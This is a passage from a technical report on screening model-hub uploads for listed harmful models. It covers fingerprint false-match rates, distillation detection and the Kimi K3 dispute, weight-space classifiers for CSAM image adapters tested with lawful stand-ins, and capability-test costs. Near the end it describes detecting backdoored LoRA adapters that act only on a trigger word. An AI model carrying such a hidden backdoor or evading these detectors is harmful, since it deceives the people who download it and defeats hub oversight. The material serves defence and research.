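Even a low false match rate can overwhelm reviewers on a large hub. Suppose a hub has 2 million models and compares each of them with a list of 50 entries, which makes 100 million comparisons. The hub has 200 altered copies of listed models, and the fingerprint detects 90% of them, or 180. The share of flags that are correct is:

```
share correct = correct flags / (correct flags + false flags)

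at one false match per million:    180 / (180 + 100)   = 64%
at one false match per 100,000:    180 / (180 + 1,000) = 15%
```

The method detects the same 180 copies in both cases, but in the second case reviewers have to examine 1,180 models to find them. If each review takes half an hour, the work grows from 140 hours to 590.

Researchers have mostly tested published methods at much higher false-flag rates. At 0.1%, the strictest setting in the LoRA-Hash tests, the hub would get 100,000 false flags, and only 0.2% of all flags would be correct. At the 2.69% that Liu and colleagues reported, it would get 2.69 million false flags, more than one for every model on the site.

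Checking only new uploads reduces the workload. With 5,000 uploads a day, the hub would make 250,000 comparisons a day and, at one false flag per million comparisons, get a false flag about every four days. Correct flags would also be rarer, so the share of flags that are wrong would fall only if new uploads are more likely than old ones to be copies.

The small tests above cannot establish a false-match rate of one in a million. If a method makes no false matches in *n* independent comparisons, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For the 141 unrelated pairs in the test by Zhu and colleagues, that is roughly 2%. Supporting a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million comparisons without a false match. An operator could get these by comparing 50 listed models with 60,000 unrelated ones, although the uncertainty would be larger because each model appears in many pairs.

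The hub could also limit false flags by using the exact version of the independence test and flagging only pairs with a p-value below 10<sup>−12</sup>. If the test's assumptions hold, unrelated models fall below that threshold only once in a trillion comparisons, so the expected number of false flags over 100 million comparisons would be 0.0001. The related pairs in the published test had p-values far below the threshold, so the hub would still have caught them.

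A hub can first use a quick fingerprint with a loose threshold, then run the independence test, which is the most demanding, only on the models that match. It can also read the file headers and skip uploads whose design differs from the listed model's, though it will then miss copies with a changed design. Skipping them saves a lot of computing but may remove few false matches, since the models most likely to match by mistake have the same design.

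### Descent is not danger

The calculation above treats a match as false only if the two models are unrelated. But a fingerprint can correctly identify a model's ancestry and still flag a harmless model.

A model fine-tuned from a listed one for an ordinary purpose may be harmless but would still closely match its parent. The finance, mathematics and programming models that Zhang and colleagues tested all had REEF scores above 0.99 when compared with Llama-2-7B.

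Harmless models made from the same base model as a listed one are a larger problem. Suppose each of the 50 listed models has 10,000 such relatives on the hub. A fingerprint that detects common ancestry could produce up to 500,000 flags for these relatives, and only about 0.04% of all flags would be for actual copies. A stricter p-value threshold would not help, because the relatives do share an origin with the listed model.

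One possible solution is to compare what changed after the base model. The operator subtracts the base weights from both the listed model and the upload, then computes the cosine similarity of the differences. Here is an invented example with three weights:

```
                        weights               change from base
base model              1.00  2.00  3.00
listed model            1.10  1.90  3.00      0.10  -0.10   0.00
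altered copy            1.12  1.89  3.02      0.12  -0.11   0.02
harmless relative       0.98  2.01  3.12     -0.02   0.01   0.12

similarity to the listed model      all weights     changes only
altered copy                           1.000            0.99
harmless relative                      0.999           -0.17
```

Comparing full weights barely distinguishes the altered copy from the harmless relative, but comparing their changes from the base model separates them clearly. Adapters are easier to compare because an adapter file contains only these changes.

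This approach requires the operator to know the base model, which most repositories don't state. Heavy quantization can also alter the weights more than the harmful fine-tuning did, which would hide the changes the operator wants to compare. The method needs testing on real models before anyone uses it to block uploads.

A match on the changes is better evidence than a match on ancestry, but it doesn't prove that the upload is dangerous. Hubs could reasonably block a close match that differs from the listed model only by rounding or a change of format, but they would need to test an upload that has been trained further before blocking it.

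## Models rebuilt by distillation or retraining

A lineage fingerprint detects traces of inherited weights. But somebody can reproduce a listed model's abilities without inheriting its weights, either by training another model to imitate it (distillation) or by repeating the training that made it dangerous. A list of files does not detect models rebuilt in either way. The easier a model is to rebuild, the more this matters, and rebuilding can take anything from minutes on one graphics processor (GPU) to hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing.

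### How distillation works

Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. A typical project has four steps:

1. The developer collects questions that call for the ability the student should learn.
2. The teacher answers them, preferably with its step-by-step reasoning.
3. The developer throws out wrong or poor answers.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights so that it becomes more likely to give the remaining answers.

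The fourth step works one token at a time. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and training reduces the difference between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. A common measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

```
difference = sum of p × ln(p / q)
```

Here *p* is the teacher's probability for a token and *q* is the student's. Suppose both models have to continue the sentence "The sky is" and know only three words:

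```
                          blue   clear   falling   difference
teacher                   0.70   0.20    0.10
student before training   0.40   0.40    0.20      0.184
student after training    0.60   0.25    0.15      0.023
```

The difference would be zero if the two sets of probabilities were equal.

Many commercial services return only text, without the probabilities. The student can still learn from the text by minimising −ln *q* for each word the teacher wrote. In the example, if the teacher wrote "blue", this number falls from 0.92 to 0.51. The teacher writes "blue" 70% of the time and "clear" 20% of the time, so training on many answers moves the student towards the same probabilities.

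### Why the weights don't show the link

Two models can behave identically and have nothing in common inside. Here are two tiny ones that both multiply their input by 6:

```
teacher   y = 2 × (3 × x)             weights 2, 3
student   y = 1 × x + 2 × x + 3 × x   weights 1, 2, 3
```

The lists don't even have the same length, so there is no cosine similarity to compute.

In practice, a student model usually starts as a model that someone else trained. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, made small versions of its R1 model by training existing Qwen models on R1's answers. A weight fingerprint would correctly identify such a student as a descendant of Qwen, but it learned its reasoning style from R1. If R1 were on a list and Qwen were not, the student would pass the check.

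### Detecting a teacher from behaviour

A student model's writing resembles its teacher's in some ways. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) looked for these similarities in models trained to summarise, answer questions and follow instructions. Their method needs only text from the student and from a fixed set of candidate teachers. Shared phrases alone were unreliable evidence of which teacher was used. Grammatical patterns worked better, because students tended to arrange nouns, verbs and other parts of speech as their teachers did.

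*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes a way to detect distillation when the student model's weights are available, as they are on a hub. The method doesn't need the teacher's weights and can also choose between candidate teachers.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, measured how well a suspected student predicts each candidate's answers, then compared the result with an earlier version of the same model. In this invented example, the numbers are averages of −ln *q* per token, so lower means better prediction:

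```
                        earlier version   student   improvement
answers of teacher A         1.20           0.90        0.30
answers of teacher B         0.80           0.75        0.05
answers of teacher C         1.50           1.42        0.08
```

The student predicts B's answers better than A's, but its earlier version already predicted B's answers well. Its predictions improved more for A's answers, which suggests that A is the teacher. Without the comparison to an earlier version, this measure did not identify the right teacher for any of the 12 students that had learned from GPT-OSS-120B or Qwen3-8B.

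With the comparison, the method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues had trained. It also identified R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven models that other developers had distilled from it. The signal appeared after a student had trained on only 32 answers.

These results depend on seeing the teacher's reasoning. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, accuracy on the seven models fell from 100% to zero. Giving the teacher unusual instructions also hid its style, and accuracy in that test fell to 50%, or 75% after a correction.

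In all of these tests, the right teacher was among the candidates. A hub can't assume that, so the method must also reject every candidate when the true teacher is missing. Rawat and colleagues tested this by removing the true teacher and checking whether the top candidate's lead still exceeded a threshold.

| How they set the threshold | Students correctly linked to their teacher | False accusations with the teacher removed |
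|---|---|---|
| Using other students of the same teachers | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Without any student of the teacher in question | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Using other models distilled from R1 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The method linked all 12 students of the two reasoning models to their teachers but only one of the seven students of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which doesn't write out long reasoning. The zeros are limited evidence of a low false-accusation rate, since a method with a true rate of 5% would still have about a 38% chance of making none in 19 trials. The five errors in the middle row show what may happen with a newly listed model. An operator that holds the listed weights could reduce this risk by distilling a few harmless test students from the model and using them to set the threshold.

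A developer can make detection easier by watermarking its model's answers with a faint statistical pattern in the choice of words. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a method for finding traces of this pattern in a student model without access to its weights. The method detected 96–100% of students for each of four teachers at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In a harder test, with 24 student designs and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it detected 45%, compared with 1.3% for an older method. On a hub with 2 million models, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 100,000 wrong flags for a single teacher, and a 0.1% rate would produce about 2,000.

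| Method | Needed from the student | Needed from the teacher | Can it name the teacher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wadhwa and colleagues | text | text | yes, from a fixed set |
| *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* | weights | no weights | yes, from a fixed set |
| Rawat and colleagues | probabilities, and an earlier version of the model | answers with reasoning | yes, but less reliable for unfamiliar teachers |
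| *Watermark Basins* | text | watermarked answers | only a teacher with a known watermark |

None of these methods is ready to block an upload automatically. Even a correct result shows only which model the student model learned from, so a hub should treat it at most as a reason to test the student.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

A dispute over Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how hard it is to prove distillation in public. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the US president's science and technology adviser, wrote that Moonshot had "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. He also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching US models to avoid detection.

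The most detailed evidence came from Anthropic, the teacher model's developer. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the company attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot. It said the requests came through hundreds of fraudulent accounts and carried data matching the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. If that is right, it is strong evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's answers. It doesn't show which answers were used to train K3, and Anthropic published its account long before K3 came out.

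Evidence from the student model was weaker. The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of responses. However, a model could learn to call itself Claude from conversations posted online. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that telling K3 to act as Claude did not change its style, and suggests that any Claude material had blended into K3's ordinary manner.

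Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and that nobody trains a frontier model in two weeks (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). This is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, but it doesn't rule out a short final round of training on them or the use of older Claude models. Other critics objected that US officials had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

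In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency CISA accused several Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and a pretext for monopoly, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. At the end of the month OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. OpenAI said a core group in a campaign of more than 15,000 users was linked to Moonshot. Moonshot had earlier denied developing its models through distillation.

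IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* covers later accusations about newer Chinese models and notes that no independent party has published server logs or training data to support them. Outsiders have little to check because the teacher model's company holds the logs and the student model's company holds the training data.

Independent researchers could test K3's weights for signs of distillation by applying the method of Rawat and colleagues with an earlier Kimi model as the reference, though the test would work poorly if Anthropic's models hid their full reasoning. A positive result would still need careful interpretation, because a model may be distilled from another model that was itself distilled from a third. Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works for OpenAI, found tentative signs that R1 had itself been distilled from OpenAI's o1 or from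 a Qwen model. A list operator should not accept an accusation of distillation as grounds for an entry, even from a company with good evidence that somebody harvested its models' answers.

### Repeating the training

Retraining requires suitable data but no teacher model. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation by Text-to-Image Models* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) studied how easily retraining restores an ability that developers have tried to keep out of an image generator.

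The researchers tested filtering as a defence. A developer removes pictures of children from the training data so that the model can't combine learned features of children with those of adult sexual content. For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers used pictures of a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in. They trained image generators on filtered and unfiltered data, and people then judged whether the generated images showed a child wearing glasses.

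Filtering made the task only slightly harder. The best automatic detector found only about 94% of the pictures of children, and a user of a filtered model was still very likely to get the stand-in within 12 attempts. After fine-tuning on 1,000 pictures, the filtered model needed roughly as many attempts as the unfiltered one, although the children in its pictures still looked about two years older. Fine-tuning could restore the ability to produce the stand-in even after perfect filtering.

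The stand-in can't show how well a retrained model would produce actual abuse images, and the models were trained on far less data than commercial ones. But the result fits what offenders already do with openly available generators, and the fine-tuning took 16 minutes on one GPU.

After a small adapter is added to a hash list, its maker can produce another in less time than an assessor needs to open a case. The new adapter starts from new random numbers, so its SHA-256 hash will differ, and a perceptual hash may not match it either. If the maker merges it into a popular base model, a lineage fingerprint will identify only that base model.

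Adapters are still worth listing because most people who use one did not make it. Civitai has blocked several hundred uploads, which shows that people try to bring back the same files. But listing an adapter only removes a convenient copy, and anyone with the data and modest skill can make another with the same ability. Operators should therefore keep the paperwork for adapters short where the law already provides a clear definition. They should also pass on evidence about makers who keep returning, since closing an account may achieve more than listing another of its files.

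### What makes rebuilding difficult

Access to a teacher model is the main obstacle to distilling a closed model. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic has said that early evidence suggested new safeguards cut the data harvested by distillers by 90–99%, and that it often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. The same report cites anonymous claims that Chinese companies then turned to OpenAI, so one company's defences may mostly push distillers to other providers. A commercial teacher may also refuse dangerous questions, leaving the student model no useful answers to imitate.

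Blocking downloads of an open or leaked model only stops people who don't already have a copy. Anyone who has one can query it without limit, train a student model on its outputs, and publish the student, whose files won't match any hash on the list.

A student model that is already capable can need little training data. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, a Romanian summary of a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages and used these to train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. For abilities that depend on secret or illegal material, collecting the examples may take much longer than the training.

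Successful distillation also depends on skill. Of the 24 student models that Rawat and colleagues trained, five did not beat their starting model on both mathematics tests. The strongest teacher isn't always the best choice. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) presents a way to choose a teacher that suits the student. Students of teachers chosen this way did 7% better on one mathematics test and 2% better on another than students of the best-performing teacher.

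Students also tend to learn long tasks incompletely. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) explains that a student practises each step from a position the teacher reached. When the student works alone, small errors lead it to positions it never saw in training. If it has a 98% chance of getting each step right and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a 10-step task 82% of the time but a 50-step task only 36% of the time. A student that copies a teacher's short answers well may therefore still fail at a long cyberattack. To address this, the paper recommends training on correct answers that are also close to what the student could have written itself.

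### What rebuilding costs, and whom a list would delay

Creţu and colleagues report that training an adapter for an image generator took 16 minutes, while training the original Stable Diffusion 1 models took tens of thousands of GPU-hours. Even 20,000 hours would be 75,000 times as long, though the hardware was different.

The computing for a distilled language model can be estimated from the Shanghai project. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Assume 4,000 tokens per example, three passes through the data and a GPU that completes 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second:

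```
tokens       10,750 × 4,000 × 3             = 129 million
operations   6 × 72 billion × 129 million   = 5.6 × 10^19
GPU time     140,000 seconds                = about 39 hours
```

A reasonable minimum for training a frontier-scale model from scratch is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the withdrawn US export rule. The same GPU would need about 70 million hours to perform them. The last column below is based on a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour and leaves out staff, data and failed attempts.

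| What somebody rebuilds | GPU time | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter for an image generator | 16 minutes (published) | under $1 |
| Distilled 72-billion-weight model, starting from an open model | about 39 hours (estimate) | about $120 |
| Original Stable Diffusion 1 models | tens of thousands of hours (published) | $60,000 or more |
| Frontier-scale language model from scratch | about 70 million hours (estimate) | about $210 million |

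The cost in the second row is low because someone else paid to train the open model. Buying the teacher's answers would add little. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, 10,750 answers of 4,000 tokens each would cost $430. Even the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot would cost only about $136,000 at the same length.

Someone who makes an adapter can replace it in minutes, so a hash list would hardly delay them. The list would delay people who can't train an adapter themselves, but only until they find a copy elsewhere.

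Rebuilding a distilled mid-sized model might take days or weeks, mostly to collect answers, filter them and repeat failed runs. It would take less time if the training examples were still online. Makers sometimes publish these examples as a dataset, so an operator that lists a model should also look for its dataset and list it if it serves the same harmful purpose. Anybody who already has the dataset can start training the same day.

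A list would impose a long delay only for a frontier-scale model, because very few organisations could repeat the training. Distillation lowers the cost but doesn't remove it, since a student model of similar ability must itself be large, and Anthropic argues that extraction on that scale also requires advanced chips. If a frontier model is blocked, most people would realistically have to wait for a comparable open one, which may take only months for cyber skills. The list causes this delay only if copies of the blocked model are hard to find outside the participating hubs.

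## Screening weights for what a model was trained to do

Someone who rebuilds a listed model produces new weights that match nothing on the list, but the new model is still trained on similar data. A hub could check every upload for signs of that training, much as platforms use classifiers to find abuse images that nobody has listed yet. Researchers have made the most progress with LoRA adapters for image generators.

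### Why hubs don't simply run the model

The obvious way to test a model is to prompt it and examine its output, but for CSAM this may itself be a crime. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation without Generation* that attempting to generate CSAM is unlawful in the US and some other places, whatever the tester's intent. Innocent prompts don't remove the risk, because some models produce CSAM without being asked.

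Britain's defence for authorised testers addresses the same problem. The government proposed it in November 2025, telling the House of Lords that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy from testing", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The proposal also covered tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The defence does not protect a hub that lacks authorisation.

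Running every uploaded model is also expensive. Civitai told Thorn that it had looked into using a dedicated GPU cluster to run models with fixed prompts and check the pictures automatically. Portnoff and Simpson report that Civitai lacked the hardware to do this at full scale but expected to launch a trial version later in 2025. In April 2026, Suriyakumar and colleagues still described Civitai as relying on users and outsiders to report harmful models. Fixed prompts would also miss some harmful models, since Civitai had found that certain models produce harmful output only with particular prompts.

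Descriptions and metadata can't replace examining the weights, because uploaders can edit them and the metadata is often sparse. For *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), Africa, Heine and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute collected the descriptions and metadata of 63,288 image adapters from a large hub. About 21% of the adapters came from a training program that records its settings in detail. Another 45% came from one that stores little more than the base model, the length of training and a trigger word.

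### Finding an adapter's strongest change

Africa and colleagues read the subject of an adapter from its weights, without running it. An adapter adds an array of changes, ΔW, to an array in the base model. Multiplying ΔW by an input gives what the adapter adds to that layer's output. Here is an invented example:

```
ΔW  =   3   6
        4   8

input (1, 0)   adds (3, 4)
input (0, 1)   adds (6, 8)
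input (2, 1)   adds (12, 16)
```

The additions differ in size but all point in the same direction. Scaled to length 1, that direction is (0.6, 0.8), the leading left singular vector of ΔW, written *u*₁. Doubling the adapter's strength doubles every number in ΔW but doesn't change *u*₁.

A real adapter adds things in several directions. Singular value decomposition separates them and sorts them by strength:

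```
ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...      with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ ...
```

Each *v* describes which inputs trigger a change, each *u* describes what the change adds, and each σ gives the change's strength. An adapter trained on one subject has to add that subject to the image, so *u*₁ should depend mainly on the subject.

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method has four steps:

1. Compute ΔW for 16 arrays in the layers through which the prompt influences the picture.
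2. Find *u*₁ for each array.
3. Join the results into a list of 12,480 numbers.
4. Give the list to a simple classifier that has learned from adapters with known subjects.

This needs no GPU and produces no pictures.

### Testing with age instead of abuse

Africa and colleagues trained 300 adapters on synthetic faces of children, youths or adults, as a lawful stand-in for one element of CSAM, and another 657 on animal genera, birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. They did not use any harmful adapters. They varied the training settings at random so that the classifier could not use them as a shortcut.

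They scored the classifier by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen adapter of the right kind above a randomly chosen one of another kind. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Base model | All seven subjects | Age group | Animal genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.976 | 0.993 | 0.987 |
| SDXL | 0.997 | 0.987 | 0.940 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.998 |

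The method works on all three base models, but each model needs its own classifier, trained on adapters for that model. A hub would have to train a new classifier whenever a new base model became popular.

The scores would probably be lower on real uploads. When the researchers trained a bird classifier on adapters from one photograph collection and tested it on adapters from another, it scored 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which collection they used for training. With both collections in the training data, it scored 0.957. All the age adapters came from a single collection of faces, so the test didn't measure how much the age scores would fall on adapters from a different collection.

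The signal remained after changes to the weights that would stop an exact hash from matching. Rounding the weights to 4 bits lowered the age score only from 0.992 to 0.990, and rescaling them had no effect. Adding random noise as large as the weights lowered the score to 0.985.

The researchers also trained 60 adapters to show a particular age group only when the prompt contained a trigger word. The classifier's AUROC on these was 0.83 overall and 0.96 for children, but only 0.68 for youths. The paper compares these scores with a chance level of 0.33, which applies to accuracy with three groups. Chance for AUROC is 0.5, so the result for youths is weaker than the paper's comparison suggests.

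In a test for false flags on 627 adapters unrelated to age, the age classifier never gave any age group a probability above 70%. By the same rule of thumb as before (3/*n*), the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 0.5%.

The classifier was equally unsure about 100 adapters trained on pictures of people without age labels. This uncertainty helps avoid false flags, and it makes sense if each adapter was trained on people of several ages. Otherwise, the classifier failed to detect their ages, and it may also miss children in adapters that differ from its training examples.

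Even a perfect age classifier would flag both an adapter made to generate CSAM and one made to illustrate children's books, so a hub would need other evidence to tell them apart. A classifier for sexual content would help, but not if the adapter supplies only a child's face and the base model supplies the sexual content.

Africa and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the method works on real CSAM adapters. They also did not test it on the part of the model that reads the prompt, or on adapters that people had combined or trained repeatedly. They found two further ways to evade the method, both moderately effective, and withheld the details.

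### Gaussian probing

Suriyakumar and colleagues, some of whom work at Thorn, tested real CSAM adapters. Authorised organisations kept the files, and the researchers did not possess them or generate any abuse images.

An image generator normally starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture emerges. Gaussian probing uses this process but stops short of producing the picture:

1. Attach the adapter to its base model and give it random noise, with no prompt.
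2. Run 30 steps and record the activations in chosen layers.
3. Repeat with other noise, usually 512 or 1,024 times, and average the results.
4. Give the averages to a classifier that has learned from adapters of known types.

The classifier sorted adapters into ordinary, adult and CSAM:

| Base model | CSAM adapters found | Ordinary adapters flagged as CSAM |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 of 18 | under 1% |
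| SDXL | 34 of 34 | under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 of 74 | 4.21% |

It also flagged about 2–4% of the adult adapters. Some of these flags may be correct, because the adapters came from Civitai and their makers may have trained them on abuse images.

Detecting every CSAM adapter is impressive, but the samples are small. The true share of missed adapters could be as high as about 17% given 18 out of 18 detected, or about 4% given 74 out of 74. The researchers had good reason to withhold the adapters' sources, but outsiders therefore can't check whether a few people made most of them, which would have made the test easier.

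For FLUX.1-dev, the researchers used only four noise samples because of the model's size and security restrictions. More samples might reduce its false flags.

Africa and colleagues compared the two methods on their own adapters. Reading *u*₁ worked better for age (0.993 against 0.967), and probing worked slightly better across all seven subjects (0.986 against 0.976). Combining the methods raised the score across all seven to at least 0.993. The comparison may underrate probing, because they recorded only one layer, and Suriyakumar and colleagues got better results from several.

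Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that a hub should examine the part of the model that processes the prompt. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, examining it raised the share of adult-content adapters detected by 28 percentage points, because some adapters change only that part.

The two methods also differ in legal risk. Probing never turns its results into a picture, and its inventors present it as legally viable. But the model still runs the denoising steps, and the numbers it produces might count as a visual depiction under US law. A hub should take legal advice before using probing on suspected CSAM models. Reading *u*₁ avoids this question because the model never runs.

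### Earlier classifiers for image adapters

Duszenko and Bielak (2025), in *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models*, built a much larger collection of 100,000 Stable Diffusion adapters, which took 2,096 GPU-hours. A classifier using the raw weights identified the correct subject out of ten for 93% of adapters when it was trained and tested on a collection of 50,000. With a collection of 1,000, its accuracy was 16%, compared with 42% for the best alternative. Nobody is likely to have thousands of confirmed CSAM adapters to train on, so a compact summary such as *u*₁ is more practical than the raw weights.

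They also report 98% accuracy at detecting adapters trained on explicit pictures, but the experiment used only 160 adapters, with a fifth of them used for the final check. The explicit adapters were trained on anime and manga drawings and the others on a general image collection, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise drawings. All the adapters also had the same size and training settings, unlike those on a hub.

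*Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes combining four kinds of checks, including inspecting the model's weights and the steps by which it generates an image. It leaves controlled experiments to future work.

### What happens on a large hub

Suppose a hub receives 100,000 new adapters, of which 100 were made for CSAM, and the classifier finds all 100:

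```
false-flag rate    correct flags    false flags    share correct
0.5%                    100              500            17%
1%                      100              999             9%
4.21%                   100            4,206             2%
```

The last row is the most worrying, because 69% of the adapters in the survey by Africa and colleagues were for FLUX models. Only 4% were for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the base model in their main test.

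With so many false flags, a hub shouldn't block uploads on the classifier's result alone. It could hold back the highest-scoring files while a person examines the description, sample pictures and training captions, and send the most suspicious ones to an organisation with permission to test them. Once somebody confirms that an adapter is illegal, its hash can go on a shared list.

### Traces of training in language models

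Training also leaves traces in language models. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, looked for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. A backdoor is a simple rule, so one direction tends to dominate the adapter's changes. One way to measure this is to divide the largest singular value by the sum of them all. With invented values:

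```
backdoored adapter    9, 1, 1, 1     9 / 12 = 75%
ordinary adapter      4, 3, 3, 2     4 / 12 = 33%
```

The detector combines this with four other statistics. In a test on adapters for a small Llama model, it found 48 of 50 backdoored adapters and wrongly flagged one of 50 clean ones. All the adapters had the same rank (the width of their thin arrays), and the method assumes attackers don't try to evade it.

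This helps protect people who download adapters, but it probably won't detect a model tuned for cyberattacks. Finding and exploiting software flaws takes many different skills, so training for it is unlikely to leave such a simple pattern.

Other methods try to identify the subject of the training. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and examine the leading singular vectors. In commercial models, they found signs of training on mathematics, emoji use and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) also uses both sets of weights, but to select text that resembles the fine-tuning data. Another model trained on the selected text performed well on the same task, even when the text to choose from included none of the original data.

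*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) goes further and predicts the mixture of texts in a model's training data, though its tests are small-scale stand-ins for the real problem.

The subject a model was trained on doesn't show how skilled the model is or what its maker intends. Training on reports of software flaws could produce a model that is useful to attackers, to defenders or to neither. For image adapters, the training subject indicates the potential harm much more directly.

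Methods that look for changes from a base model also can't assess a general model trained from scratch, because it has no earlier version to compare against. Its cyber or biological ability may come from ordinary programming and science texts and be spread throughout the weights. If somebody then removes the model's refusals, comparing the two versions may reveal that change but not the dangerous ability, which both versions have.

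### What capability tests would cost

A hub would need to test what these models can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's two-stage plan for such testing. The first stage uses public benchmarks, such as WMDP for biology and Cybench for cyberattacks. The second stage, for biology, compares the model with experts and may include safe laboratory experiments by people with and without the model's help.

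The first stage needs few resources, but its results are easy to misread. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of risks and safeguards, warns that scores can be too high if a model's training data resembled the test questions. It also recommends testing models again after attempts to fine-tune them for misuse. Counting refusals is not enough, because in one test the review cites, refusals were a poor guide to the risk of the protein sequences that models generated.

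Here are rough computing costs for screening 1,000 uploads at $3 per GPU-hour:

| Check | Assumption for each upload | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading *u*₁ from an image adapter | ordinary processor | 0 | very low |
| Gaussian probing of an image adapter | 512 samples, 1 second each | 142 | $430 |
| Questions for a language model with 8 billion weights | 5 minutes, including loading | 83 | $250 |
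| Long cyber tasks for the same language model | 100 million tokens at 2,000 a second | 13,900 | $42,000 |

The costs exclude staff, and larger models would cost more to screen. Tests with experts or laboratory volunteers would take weeks and could never be part of an upload check.

A large hub could afford to test every new language model on some questions, but not on long cyber tasks. It could reserve the long tasks for new general models above a certain size and for fine-tuned models whose descriptions or scores suggest dangerous skills. For ordinary conversions, it could reuse the original model's result if a lineage fingerprint confirms the link. Testing ten models a day at the assumed size would then cost about $420 in computing.

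## Adding the check to a hub's upload scanning

Large hubs already scan uploads for malicious code, so they can add a check for listed models to those scans. Hugging Face's documentation shows where this check could go and what the existing scans miss.

### What happens to a file on Hugging Face

Much of the work takes place on the uploader's own computer. According to Hugging Face's *Upload Protocol*, the upload program does the following:

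1. It cuts the file into chunks of about 64 KB and hashes each one.
2. It looks up some of the hashes to find chunks that Hugging Face already stores, which it doesn't need to send again.
3. It compresses the new chunks, packs them into bundles of up to 64 MB and sends the bundles.
4. It sends a recipe for rebuilding the file from its chunks, together with the SHA-256 hash of the whole file.
5. It adds a small pointer file containing the SHA-256 hash to the repository.

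Hugging Face's *MDB Shard File Format Specification* requires the SHA-256 hash for models, datasets and Spaces (apps that run on the site). The hash is optional for Storage Buckets, a newer service that doesn't use pointer files.

Each commit triggers a ClamAV scan, which can take a few minutes, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. Cisco has announced that it will scan all public files on the hub with an updated version of ClamAV.

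ClamAV doesn't cover attacks hidden in pickle files, so Hugging Face has a separate scanner for those. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a pickle file as a series of instructions that can import functions from Python libraries and run them. A weight file needs a few harmless functions to rebuild its arrays. A malicious one may import `exec`, which runs any text as program code. The scanner lists a file's imports without loading the file and highlights suspicious ones, as in this invented example:

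```
file A imports    OrderedDict, FloatStorage
file B imports    OrderedDict, exec             suspicious
```

The security companies Protect AI and JFrog also scan model files on the hub. Some harmless models contain code, so JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds before flagging a file as malicious, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*.

Since October 2025, Hugging Face has also looked up files on VirusTotal. According to the text of the company's announcement, *add virus total colab blog post* (XciD and pcuenca, 2025), when someone opens a repository or file page, Hugging Face compares the file's hash with VirusTotal's database and shows any earlier result, without sharing the file itself. This process is only a lookup, although Hugging Face promises continuous scanning of more than 2.2 million public repositories. If VirusTotal has never analysed a file, there is no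 result to show.

| Check | What it examines | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | contents of each file | known malware |
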